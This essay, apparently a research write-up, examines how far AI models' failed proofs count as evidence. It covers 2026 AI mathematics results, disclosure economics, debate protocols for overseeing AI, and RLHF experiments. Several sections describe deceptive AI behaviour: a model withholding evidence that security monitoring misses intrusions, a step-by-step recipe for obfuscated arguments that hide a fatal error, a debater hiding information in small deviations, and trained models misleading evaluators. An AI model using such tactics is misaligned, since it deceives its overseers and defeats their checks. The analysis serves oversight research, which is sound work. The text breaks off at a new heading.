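In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, and a suitably scaled square grid comes close to his limit. For decades mathematicians widely believed that no arrangement could do much better than the grid, according to OpenAI's announcement, *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014.

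Testing small examples would probably never have revealed this. A square grid of a million points has almost 2 million pairs one unit apart, while the new formula, n^1.014, gives only about 1.2 million. It exceeds 2n only above roughly 3 × 10²¹ points. Failed searches for a counterexample among arrangements that people could draw or a computer could list were therefore very weak evidence for the conjecture.

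The Exponential Time Hypothesis states that the worst-case time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of yes-or-no variables can satisfy a list of conditions that each involve at most three of them. Computer scientists believed the hypothesis largely because decades of work on faster algorithms had only slowed the exponential growth. Nobody expected a proof soon, because one would also have settled the P versus NP problem. In October 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis by giving a faster algorithm. According to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), OpenAI's version came with a machine-checked proof, and researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

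### What decades of failure were worth

At the start of 2026, the record for each of these four conjectures showed many years of effort and no accepted proof. If that record were strong evidence against a conjecture, it should have counted most heavily against the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open the longest and was the only one of the four that was true.

Fermat's Last Theorem went unproved for more than 350 years, which suggests that c, the chance that a true conjecture would have been proved by now, can stay very low for hard problems even after a century or more of expert effort. One case isn't enough to estimate c, but invented numbers show what a low value implies. Suppose a true conjecture of this difficulty has a 5% chance of being proved in any decade. After 80 years, c is only 34%, so the lack of a proof is 1.5 times as likely if the conjecture is false as if it is true.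 Someone who was 90% sure of the conjecture at first should still be 86% sure.

That calculation leaves out half the record, because mathematicians had also failed to refute these conjectures. Let r be the share of false conjectures that somebody refutes in a given time. A conjecture that is still open has escaped both proof and refutation, so the evidence against it is

likelihood ratio of staying open = (1 − r) / (1 − c)

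If false conjectures have an 8% chance of refutation per decade, the chance that one has been refuted after 80 years is 49%, and a false conjecture is 0.77 times as likely as a true one to still be open. The same person should now be 92% sure that the conjecture is true, slightly more than at the start. A long-open conjecture becomes less likely to be true only if true conjectures are proved faster than false ones are refuted.

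The value of c also depends on who checks the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of his proof, but the attempt ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". No human referee could have checked it, so before proof software existed, a model with the same argument would have failed to justify a true answer.

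Even much shorter proofs can be too hard for experts to follow. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz on OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years, yet she found the paper impossible to read without help from AI. The proof has a Lean certificate, but a checker who rejected every proof that an expert could not follow would have rejected it.

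### The problems OpenAI's model did not solve

The four conjectures are too few, and too carefully chosen, to show how often a failed proof attempt is informative. A larger sample comes from OpenAI, which on October 6, 2026 posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, which gives a success rate of 9%. OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 fully solved and another 27% solved in special cases.

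*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That is a brief search by the standards of research mathematics, so c is probably low.

Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples. The other 294 are general proofs, but some of these disprove a statement, so at most 294 conjectures were shown to be true and probably more than 78 were refuted. In *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Fortnow's website, seven of the 37 combinatorics entries have titles that indicate a counterexample or the failure of a proposed rule. The refuted claims include Ryser's conjecture, and the proved ones include Barnette's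 conjecture about paths that visit every corner of certain solids.

Given these totals, the model's failure to prove a conjecture is at most weak evidence that the conjecture is false. Suppose each of the 4,000 problems asked whether a conjecture was true, and half of the conjectures were. The model proved at most 294 of the 2,000 true ones, which leaves at least 1,706 among the 3,628 problems without a result. The chance that an unsolved conjecture is true would have fallen from 50% to 47% at worst. If 80% had been true to begin with, the chance would still be at least 80%. Many of the problems did not have this yes-or-no form, and some of the 294 proofs covered only special cases, but neither fact makes the failures much stronger evidence.

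Failed proof attempts reveal more about a conjecture's difficulty than about its truth. The problems the model failed to solve are probably harder, on average, than those it solved. A failure would also be more informative in a field where the model had settled most of the questions it was given. The average success rate was 9%, though, so there can't be many such fields.

The rate can also rise quickly. One of the October results was a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, whereas the Riemann hypothesis puts the relevant zeros at exactly 1/2. Leech and colleagues quote the mathematician Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined proving such a strong intermediate result without also proving the full hypothesis. The release contained no proof of the full hypothesis, but Alpöge and Claude proved it 45 days later, so it would have been wrong to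 conclude from the missing proof that the hypothesis was false.

Expert opinion before the release was right about some results and wrong about others. Aaronson reports that many researchers had doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which the model proved. The model also proved that computers with very little memory gain nothing from random choices, which hardly anyone had doubted. In 2007, Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had asked whether a classical aid could make every quantum operation efficient, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

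### Three withdrawn manuscripts

OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One of the three was about Weil classes on eight-dimensional abelian varieties, objects in algebraic geometry for which the Hodge conjecture makes a prediction.

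The sign error left the three results unproved, but it did not show that they were false. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company withdraws a paper if it cannot repair the error. Someone who had thought one of the results 80% likely before October 6 should have returned to about 80%, perhaps slightly lower because the model had tried and failed to prove it. The three withdrawals shouldn't count as three separate failures, since they all came from the same mistake.

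OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts at the same time. Some changes repaired proofs, others corrected the statements being proved, and one updated a citation. A reader who found a gap in one of these proofs on the first day might still have been wrong to give up on the theorem.

### Flawed proofs from earlier centuries

Mathematicians produced flawed proofs of true theorems long before AI models did. They have also accepted proofs of statements that later turned out to be false.

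| Claim | Proof appeared | Flaw or counterexample found | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours are enough for any map | 1879 | 1890 | Proved in 1976 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 1993 | 1993 | Proved in 1994 |
| Grunwald's theorem | 1933 | 1948 | False as stated |
| Quadratic systems have at most three limit cycles | 1955 | 1960s | Refuted around 1980 |

Alfred Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was accepted for 11 years. When a country had five neighbours, Kempe freed a colour for it by swapping colours along two chains of countries. Percy Heawood drew a map on which the two swaps interfere with each other. The map could still be coloured with four colours, so it refuted Kempe's method but not the theorem. Kempe's chains were still enough to prove that five colours suffice, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used them again in their 1976 proof of the four-colour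 theorem.

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, and a referee's questions exposed a serious gap within months. Wiles repaired it in September 1994 with Richard Taylor's help, by returning to an approach he had earlier abandoned. By 1993, other mathematicians had confirmed the theorem for every n up to 4 million. This was strong evidence that did not depend on Wiles's work, so the gap was a poor reason to doubt the theorem, even though it was a good reason to doubt his proof.

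Wilhelm Grunwald's theorem, a result in number theory, fared worse. George Whaples published a second proof in 1942, but in 1948 Shianghao Wang gave a counterexample. It relied on the fact that 16 leaves the same remainder as some eighth power when divided by any odd prime, although 16 is not itself the eighth power of a whole number. Both proofs had overlooked this special case, and the theorem is true once it is excluded.

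The fourth claim concerns limit cycles, which are isolated closed loops traced by solutions of some differential equations. Ivan Petrovsky and Evgenii Landis argued that quadratic systems of these equations could have at most three limit cycles. Other mathematicians found a gap in the argument in the 1960s, and around 1980 Chinese mathematicians constructed quadratic systems with four.

The map that exposed the flaw in Kempe's proof was not a counterexample to his theorem, but the case Grunwald overlooked was a counterexample to his. A reader who finds a flaw in a proof can therefore learn more by testing the claim on the case where the proof fails. If the claim holds there, the flaw is weaker evidence against it.

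The table lists famous examples, and forgotten failed proofs are much more common, so the even split does not mean that half of all conjectures with flawed proofs are false. Jake Boggan, whose comment Willison (2026) quotes, worked on Barnette's conjecture on and off for 24 years and once believed for a few days that he had solved it. The conjecture was true, but historians would never have counted his attempt.

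### Which cases people hear about

Three of the four conjectures from 2026 were false, but that is a poor estimate of how often long-standing conjectures fail, because a surprising reversal attracts more attention than a proof of what everyone already believed. Counterexamples made up only 21% of OpenAI's results, and even that share may be too high for conjectures in general, because a counterexample can be easier to find and check than a proof. One map was enough to refute the Jacobian conjecture, whereas a proof would have had to cover infinitely many.

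The difference is smaller for some problems. Refuting the unit distance conjecture took an infinite family of arrangements and a proof that they worked. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* notes that people also had to rewrite the proof to make it clear.

Choosing conjectures that were still open in 2026 creates another problem. By definition, nobody had proved the true ones or refuted the false ones, so c and r were both zero for them at the start of the year, and failure to find a proof could not distinguish true conjectures from false ones. A fairer test would follow every conjecture posed in, say, 1950, including those that mathematicians settled within a few years. They would have proved many of the true ones early, so c would be higher.

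Companies can also make c look too high by announcing successes without disclosing the number of attempts. OpenAI published ten results in August 2026, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems. If the rumour is right, the success rate was about 2%. Someone who saw only the ten solutions might have expected the model to solve most problems of that kind, and so given far too much weight to its failure on the next one.

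## In theory: an answerer that chooses what to show

The calculations so far mostly assume that a model gives a good argument whenever it has one. A model with its own aims might withhold a good argument if convincing the user would work against those aims. It might also defend a false answer with an argument so long that nobody can find the error. Economists have worked out what to infer when someone who may have evidence stays silent, and computer scientists have asked whether a second model could expose a hidden error.

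### When silence means the worst

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed sellers who know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost. These sellers may stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check the evidence. Both concluded that sellers will disclose everything.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 0.5. Sellers with products above 0.5 would therefore earn more by showing their evidence. Buyers would then know that silent sellers have products between 0 and 0.5, and would pay them only 0.25. Sellers between 0.25 and 0.5 would now gain by disclosing, which would lower the price paid to silent sellers to 0.125, and so on. Economists call this process unravelling, and it stops only when buyers would pay silent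 sellers nothing.

The same reasoning applies to a model whose goal is to get users to believe its answers. If it has a sound argument for every right answer, and the checker never makes a mistake, an answer without an argument must be wrong. The user doesn't have to trust the model to be honest, because a model with this goal will show any sound argument it has.

Unravelling depends on the assumption that others can check the evidence. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defends this assumption for company managers, but notes that many other studies assume people won't believe a manager's announcement unless a costly signal backs it up. For AI models, the assumption fails when the checker has a high false-pass rate. A model with a wrong answer can then offer a bad argument instead of staying silent.

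Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* also covers the case where disclosure is costly, which Robert Verrecchia analysed in 1983. If showing the evidence costs 0.1 in the example above, sellers disclose only when their quality is above 0.2. Silent sellers then have an average quality of 0.1, so a seller at exactly 0.2 gets 0.1 whether or not they disclose. A company faces this kind of cost when showing its model's reasoning would reveal it to competitors, so users should conclude less from a missing argument.

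### When there may be nothing to show

Managers often withhold earnings forecasts, even when publishing them would change the share price but not the company's earnings. Dye (1985) tried to explain why in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*. In Dye's model, investors don't know whether the manager has any information to disclose.

A seller with no evidence usually can't prove that they have none. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that buyers would then be wrong to assume the worst about every silent seller. Sellers with unfavorable evidence can therefore stay silent and pass for sellers who have no evidence.

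Suppose each seller in the example has a 50% chance of holding evidence, and those who do hide it if their quality is below some threshold t. Half of all sellers have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. A further share of t/2 have evidence and hide it, and their average quality is t/2. Averaging over both groups gives

value of silence = (1 + t²) / (2(1 + t))

A seller at the threshold must do equally well by speaking or staying silent, so the value of silence equals t. That gives t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Sellers hide everything below 0.41, and buyers value silence at 0.41 instead of 0. About 71% of sellers stay silent, and 29% of those are hiding bad news.

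This protection disappears slowly as evidence becomes more common. If 90% of sellers have evidence, those sellers hide everything below 0.24, and if 99% have it, they still hide everything below 0.09.

If a model shows only what makes its answer more believable, the chance that it holds evidence corresponds to c. With an infallible checker and even prior odds, an answer without an argument has no chance of being right if c is 1, but a 33% chance if c is 0.5. Right answers that the model can't justify therefore make its unjustified wrong answers more believable. A model that has found an error in its answer can also withhold the error, and it then looks like a model that never found a proof. Users can make unjustified wrong answers less believable by asking for arguments where the model has a record of producing them, because c is higher there.

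### Withholding an argument for a true conclusion

A system might instead want people to reject a true conclusion. Suppose a security team suspects that its monitoring software misses some intrusions and asks a model to check. The suspicion is correct and the model could prove it, but the model would rather keep the software as it is. It offers a weak argument, and the team drops the idea. Unlike a seller with a good product, who gains by disclosing the evidence, this model gains by withholding it.

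Let d be the share of good arguments for true conclusions that the system withholds. Only c(1 − d) of true conclusions then come with an argument that passes, so

likelihood ratio of failure = (1 − s) / (1 − c(1 − d))

The table uses c = 0.9, s = 0.2 and a 70% chance beforehand that the conclusion is true.

| Share withheld (d) | Likelihood ratio of failure | Chance the conclusion is true after a failure |
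|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 23% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 36% |
| 50% | 1.5 | 62% |
| 78% | 1.0 | 70% |
| 100% | 0.8 | 74% |

If the system withholds half of its good arguments, the ratio falls from 8 to about 1.5. Out of 1,000 conclusions, 385 true ones would fail instead of 70. A team unaware of the withholding would still give each failed conclusion a 23% chance of being true, when the correct figure is 62%.

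Withholding a few good arguments weakens failure as evidence most when that evidence would otherwise be strongest. When c is 0.9, withholding one good argument in ten raises the share of true conclusions that fail from 10% to 19% and nearly halves the ratio. When c is 0.3, withholding the same fraction only lowers the ratio from 1.14 to 1.10, because most true conclusions were failing anyway.

Doubt about the system's motives also limits how strongly a failure can count against a conclusion. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the system withholds every argument for conclusions of a certain kind. A true conclusion of that kind then has at least a 5% chance of failing, so failure can be at most 20 times as likely for a false conclusion as for a true one, no matter how capable the system is or how good the checker is. Asking again doesn't raise this limit, because a system that is withholding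 its argument will do so every time.

Withholding cannot make a bad argument pass, though. A user who distrusts a system's motives can therefore still rely on a strict checker's pass, but should give less weight to a failure.

If the security team knew that the model had the relevant evidence and aimed to protect the software, the team could reverse the usual inference. Such a model would have shown any proof that the software works, so its failure to show any would suggest that the software misses intrusions. Users seldom know a model's aims well enough to reason this way.

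### How debate is supposed to help

A second model might supply the argument the first withholds. In a debate, each model gains by winning, so the one defending the true conclusion has a reason to show its evidence. Debate fails if both models have a reason to hide the same thing.

When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they also hoped it would let people judge arguments too long to read. The debaters break an argument into smaller claims until they reach one that a person can check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that submits a large change to a computer program. Its opponent objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes a step that calls a software library. The model cites the library's documentation,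 and the opponent replies that the program uses a different version. The judge now only has to check which version the program uses.

In principle, the judge needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate in which one side writes out an entire computation and the other points to a step it considers wrong. If the computation has about a million steps (2²⁰ logic gates), the judge reads 23 bits in total. Twenty identify the gate the opponent has named, and the other three give the gate's claimed output and its two inputs, which is enough to tell who is right.

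These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, which real models don't have. With unlimited computing power, an honest debater can always find the opponent's error, so true claims always win and false ones always lose. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) reduces the computation an honest debater needs to a feasible amount, but it requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. This loses the main advantage of the original idea, which was to examine only a small part of an argument too large to write down.

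### Obfuscated arguments

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported a problem with having people debate physics questions in front of human judges. They had already fixed several weaknesses in the rules. For instance, they introduced a fixed format of claims and objections because dishonest debaters were avoiding precise answers. But a dishonest debater could still often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. As far as the researchers could tell, this was possible for every physics question they were studying.

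RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes, illustrates the problem. Fast tests show that it is not prime but don't reveal its factors, which nobody has published. Suppose two debaters disagree about whether it has any factors besides 1 and itself.

The honest debater says that a test found RSA-2048 not to be prime, and gives a two-part proof that the test is reliable. The first part is a lemma, and the second shows that the test is always right if the lemma is true. The dishonest debater picks some number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factors because it has none below X and none above X.

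The honest debater knows that at least one of the dishonest debater's claims is false but cannot say which. A debater who could always tell could narrow down the range and factor the number. The dishonest debater likewise says that the honest proof must contain a mistake, but that it is hard to say where.

The debaters can keep dividing their arguments into smaller claims. After 20 rounds of halving, the dishonest argument consists of about a million claims, each stating that a particular range contains no factor, and at most two of them are false. The judge sees almost the same thing in both cases.

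| | Honest proof | Obfuscated argument |
|---|---|---|
| What the opponent says | There is a mistake, but I can't locate it | There is a mistake, but I can't locate it |
| What the judge finds on checking a random step | It is always correct | It is almost always correct |

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain that an error in the proof should be much easier to find than the factors of an enormous number. The same reasoning applied to the missing bear tracks. If the opponent would have found an error in a flawed proof 95% of the time, its failure to find one multiplies the odds that the proof is sound by 20. By contrast, a failure to find one false claim among a million shows almost nothing. In physics and many other subjects, however, the judge may not know how easily a debater would have found an error.

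Other possible warning signs don't work well either. Obfuscated arguments depend on many steps, but so do many honest ones. Two honest physics arguments each had around 30 claims with less than half of their steps written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim to favour the honest side. An obfuscated argument also differs from the reasoning that led the debater to the answer, but an honest one often does too, because the debater has to replace intuitions with explicit steps.

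### How to build one

In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the debater picks a substantive claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then argues for that claim and says that the answer follows from it. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or relying on so many false claims that the answer is easy to support.

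Formal logic shows why the error is so hard to find. To defend a false statement F, choose a statement A that has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both

- A
- if A, then F

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, the first is. The debater can then support the claim A in the same way, with a new statement B that also has a 50% chance of being true, and assert both

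- if B, then A
- if "if B, then A" is true, then A

If A is false, exactly one of these two is false. If A is true, both are true and the error lies in the other half of the argument, which the debater can divide in the same way. That makes four statements, each with a 25% chance of being the false one. After ten rounds there are 1,024 statements, and exactly one is false. The debater doesn't know which one either, so cross-examination cannot force them to reveal it.

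Suppose a judge faces a 1,000-step argument that contains either no errors or one, and has time to check 50 random steps. If the judge accepts every argument in which the check finds no error, all the sound arguments pass, and so do 95% of the flawed ones. Passing therefore multiplies the odds that the argument is sound by only about 1.05. If the judge instead rejects every argument too long to check in full, sound and flawed ones alike are rejected, so the rejection of a long argument reveals nothing about the answer.

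### Confidence that experts cannot argue for

Barnes and Christiano draw a wider conclusion about c. They think experts are often justified in being 90% confident of an answer even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument that a layperson could check step by step and that would justify the same confidence.

One reason is that experts use concepts the listener lacks. An argument that takes a few lines with those concepts may become very long without them. Experts may also trust a concept because it has worked many times, as the nurses trusted their sense that an infant was ill, rather than because they can derive it from simpler principles. A model that has learned its own concepts from huge amounts of data could have the same difficulty justifying its answers to any human.

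Barnes and Christiano are judging from experience and didn't measure how often this happens. If they are right, an expert's failure to convince a layperson is weak evidence against the expert's answer.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) later proposed rules under which a debater can defeat an obfuscated argument without finding the error. The paper compares the situation to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The reviewer can be fairly sure that it contains bugs without being able to say where. The proposed rules let a debater express this kind of doubt as probabilities.

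It has two players, a prover that defends an answer and an estimator that assesses the prover's claims:

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator says how likely it is to be right.
2. The prover breaks its claim into several smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for these smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The prover picks one whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
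5. That claim becomes the new main claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly.

The score in each round depends on how the estimator's probability for the main claim compares with its probabilities for the smaller ones. If these are inconsistent, the prover gains points when the inconsistency is in the direction it predicted and loses points when it is in the other direction. In the last round, the score depends on how the estimator's probability compares with the person's verdict. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

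Suppose the prover falsely claims that a number has no factors. It divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these ten claims is false. The estimator runs a fast test, which shows that the number has a factor but not which range contains it. It therefore treats exactly one claim as false and assigns each a 90% chance of being true.

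To gain points, the prover has to say where this 90% is wrong. If it picks a range at random and says the figure is too low, it is right nine times out of ten and gains 0.1 each time. The other time it loses 0.9, so on average it gains nothing. The prover can't gain from an error it can't locate. In an ordinary debate, by contrast, the honest side would have had to find the error.

### The price of stability

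The estimator could use the same trick against a true claim. Suppose the number has no factors and all ten claims are true, but the estimator still predicts that one of them is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. It is completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 percentage points off on each of the smaller ones, so an honest prover can gain only a little by pointing to any one of them.

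The protocol makes up for this by raising the stakes each round, by an amount that depends on how sensitive the argument is to small errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, at every step, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong. The stakes then have to grow by a factor of ρ each round.

An argument that needs all ten of its claims has ρ = 10, since a 10% chance of error in each claim can make the conclusion certainly false. An argument based on a majority of the evidence is more stable. If two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those studies (a sixth of the total) would have to be wrong to change the majority, so ρ = 4.

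The difference matters because the protocol needs roughly ρ^d debates, where d is the number of rounds, before training gives a useful signal. With five rounds and ten claims in each round, ρ = 4 means about 1,000 debates. An all-or-nothing argument with ρ = 10 needs about 100,000, as many as there are final claims, so the protocol is no more efficient than examining every branch.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. The first is that an honest prover can always earn a certain minimum reward if it can find a sufficiently stable argument and knows the answer to every claim in it. The second, which doesn't need stability, is that some estimator can hold a dishonest prover's average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. Three new co-authors corrected an error in the definition of stability in the first version of the proof.

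The theory also has practical limits. In the proof, the computation the estimator needs grows eightfold with each extra claim in a round, so ten claims multiply it by about a billion. The second guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't identify which answers are right. In a discussion of the protocol, Irving added that it requires the two models to have similar knowledge. If the prover is much stronger, it may be able to exploit an error that the estimator has no way to suspect.

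### The true answers that get lost

The protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe choice. It keeps s low but also lowers c.

Barnes, replying to Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, praised the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of the original problem. She had "always" thought of obfuscated arguments as "a completeness problem". A judge could already avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and the hard part was doing so without also losing the honest arguments that look the same. She did not think the new protocol solved the examples in the 2020 report, and she pointed out that its stability requirement excludes proofs in which every step has to be correct.

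She was more hopeful about two other possibilities. Obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct for most claims or because honest debaters can usually find a short and stable argument. She thought the honest debaters in her experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. Or someone might find rules for telling when a debater would have known where to look for an error. Those rules would accept the proof of the primality test and reject the argument about ranges of factors.

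Brown-Cohen and Irving proved that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for each claim that people judge directly. The judge then has to know whether the evidence is independent. Ten news articles may look like strong support for a claim even if they all copied the same press release.

How much a loss under these rules counts against an answer therefore depends on the subject. Many separate studies usually bear on whether a drug works, so a true answer should have a stable argument, and failure to find one is a reason for doubt. A true answer in mathematics may have only one known proof, which a single wrong step would ruin. If human judges have to assess such a proof, its failure is much weaker evidence against the answer.

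### Why better rules may not be enough

More recent work suggests that no rules of this kind can avoid the problem. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe a simpler protocol. The first debater breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which are true. If its opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, the first debater loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks one of the smaller claims at random, using probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim.

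Suppose the first debater claims that two thirds of published papers support a statistical assumption, and therefore that a majority do. If most papers do not support it, the debater must have misreported at least a quarter of the papers it cited as support. An opponent who picks one of the cited papers at random has at least a 25% chance of catching a false claim, even without knowing which papers were misreported. The chance of doing this in three rounds in a row is at least 1 in 64, and repeating the whole debate 192 times raises the chance of succeeding at least once to 95%.

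If the debater instead claims that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50. The protocol rejects such arguments. Unlike prover-estimator debate, the protocol gives a guarantee for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does.

Li and colleagues also prove that any protocol that can only ask people for verdicts needs roughly ρ^d human judgements to reliably find a false claim in a sensitive argument. A dishonest debater can spread the possible locations of an error so widely that fewer checks would probably miss it. Some true answers will therefore fail whatever the debate's design, unless the protocol can exploit something about how people reach their verdicts.

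Removing the second debater leads to a similar limit. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that developers can count on having two equally capable models, one of which is truthful. They show that a single model can prove the result of a long computation to a checker who consults people only a few times. Their main method works if the result would stay the same even if a small share of the people's answers were wrong. When the result tolerates errors in 1% of the answers, the checker needs to verify on the order of a hundred of them, even if the computation used millions, but the checker has to verify them all when the result depends on every answer.

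Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people each question and taking the majority answer, which makes the result less sensitive to individual mistakes. To avoid human judgement where possible, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that debaters could give machine-checked proofs of mathematical claims and debate only the rest. The software would catch even a single error hidden in a long proof. For claims that people have to judge, Li and colleagues think there is good reason to distrust arguments that are sensitive to individual mistakes anyway. If people judge each of 99 steps correctly 99% of the time, they will judge all of them correctly only 37% of the time.

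### Judges' mistakes and selective honesty

Human mistakes may matter even more when developers use debates to train a model. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), the debaters don't know in advance which arguments the judge will accept and have to learn this from the verdicts. For some problems, debaters who oppose each other can never learn to give the right answers, while debaters who cooperate would make only a limited number of mistakes.

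Lechner and colleagues also show that a few wrong verdicts can cause many wrong answers. When a model learns from ordinary labelled examples, its error rate can approach the share of labels that are wrong. In debate, however, there are problems for which each wrong verdict leads to ten or more wrong answers, and the multiplier can be made as large as you like by choosing other problems. On a problem with a multiplier of ten, a judge who is wrong 1% of the time could train a model that is wrong 10% of the time. These are worst cases, and nobody knows how common they are in practice.

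A debater that makes only true claims and wins with the right answer can still choose which true claims to present. It might prove that a plan is affordable and leave out its evidence that the plan is dangerous. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) study how far a debater can pursue a hidden aim of this kind without reducing its chance of winning.

In the 2024 debate protocol, one debater reports a long series of probabilities and its opponent can challenge any of them. The judge upholds a challenge only if the reported figure is off by more than a set margin. The debater can therefore make each figure slightly too high or too low without losing a challenge, and use these deviations to convey information unrelated to the question. Each deviation conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

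Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a consistent bias. This makes it harder to deviate in the same direction every time, but it gives the judge more work and doesn't guarantee that the debate conveys nothing else. A user who receives a sound argument can still believe its conclusion, but can't assume that the model has mentioned everything else that matters, because the rules reward it only for getting the answer right.

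## Experiments on models with a motive to mislead

A model trying to mislead its users could make wrong answers pass the checker, which raises s, or make right answers fail, which lowers c. It could also support an answer with an argument that played no part in producing it. Researchers have tested parts of each strategy, mostly in settings they designed for these tests.

### Training that makes wrong answers convincing

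Training can make a model misleading even if the model has no aims of its own. Developers often have people rate a model's outputs, train a second model to predict the ratings, and reward the first model for outputs with high predicted ratings. This method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), rewards outputs that people approve of, including those with errors they miss.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested two small models that are now obsolete. One read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge each program, which they could run on their own test cases.

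For the questions, the researchers tried one reward that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments and another that imitated the preferences of people who compare chatbots online. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

| Reward based on | Wrong answers accepted before training (s) | Wrong answers accepted after training (s) | Evaluators' error rate before | Evaluators' error rate after |
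|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The models' accuracy hardly improved, but s rose sharply. If c had stayed the same, the likelihood ratio of failure would have fallen by 41%, 44% and 26% in the three cases.

Evaluators approved 14 percentage points more programs after training, and their error rate rose by the same amount. If accuracy stayed constant, nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs, which suggests that c did not change. By the same calculation, the reward based on verdicts led evaluators to accept more wrong answers and fewer right ones, so c probably fell while s rose.

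Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often revealed the error, for instance by defending one choice but concluding with the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more convincing. The training thus reduced self-contradiction, one of the few clues that helped readers in Kim and colleagues' study of explanations.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being right instead of seeming right, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The experiment doesn't show whether the models had any information that their answers were wrong, because the flawed reward favours persuasive arguments either way.

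### Siding with the grader

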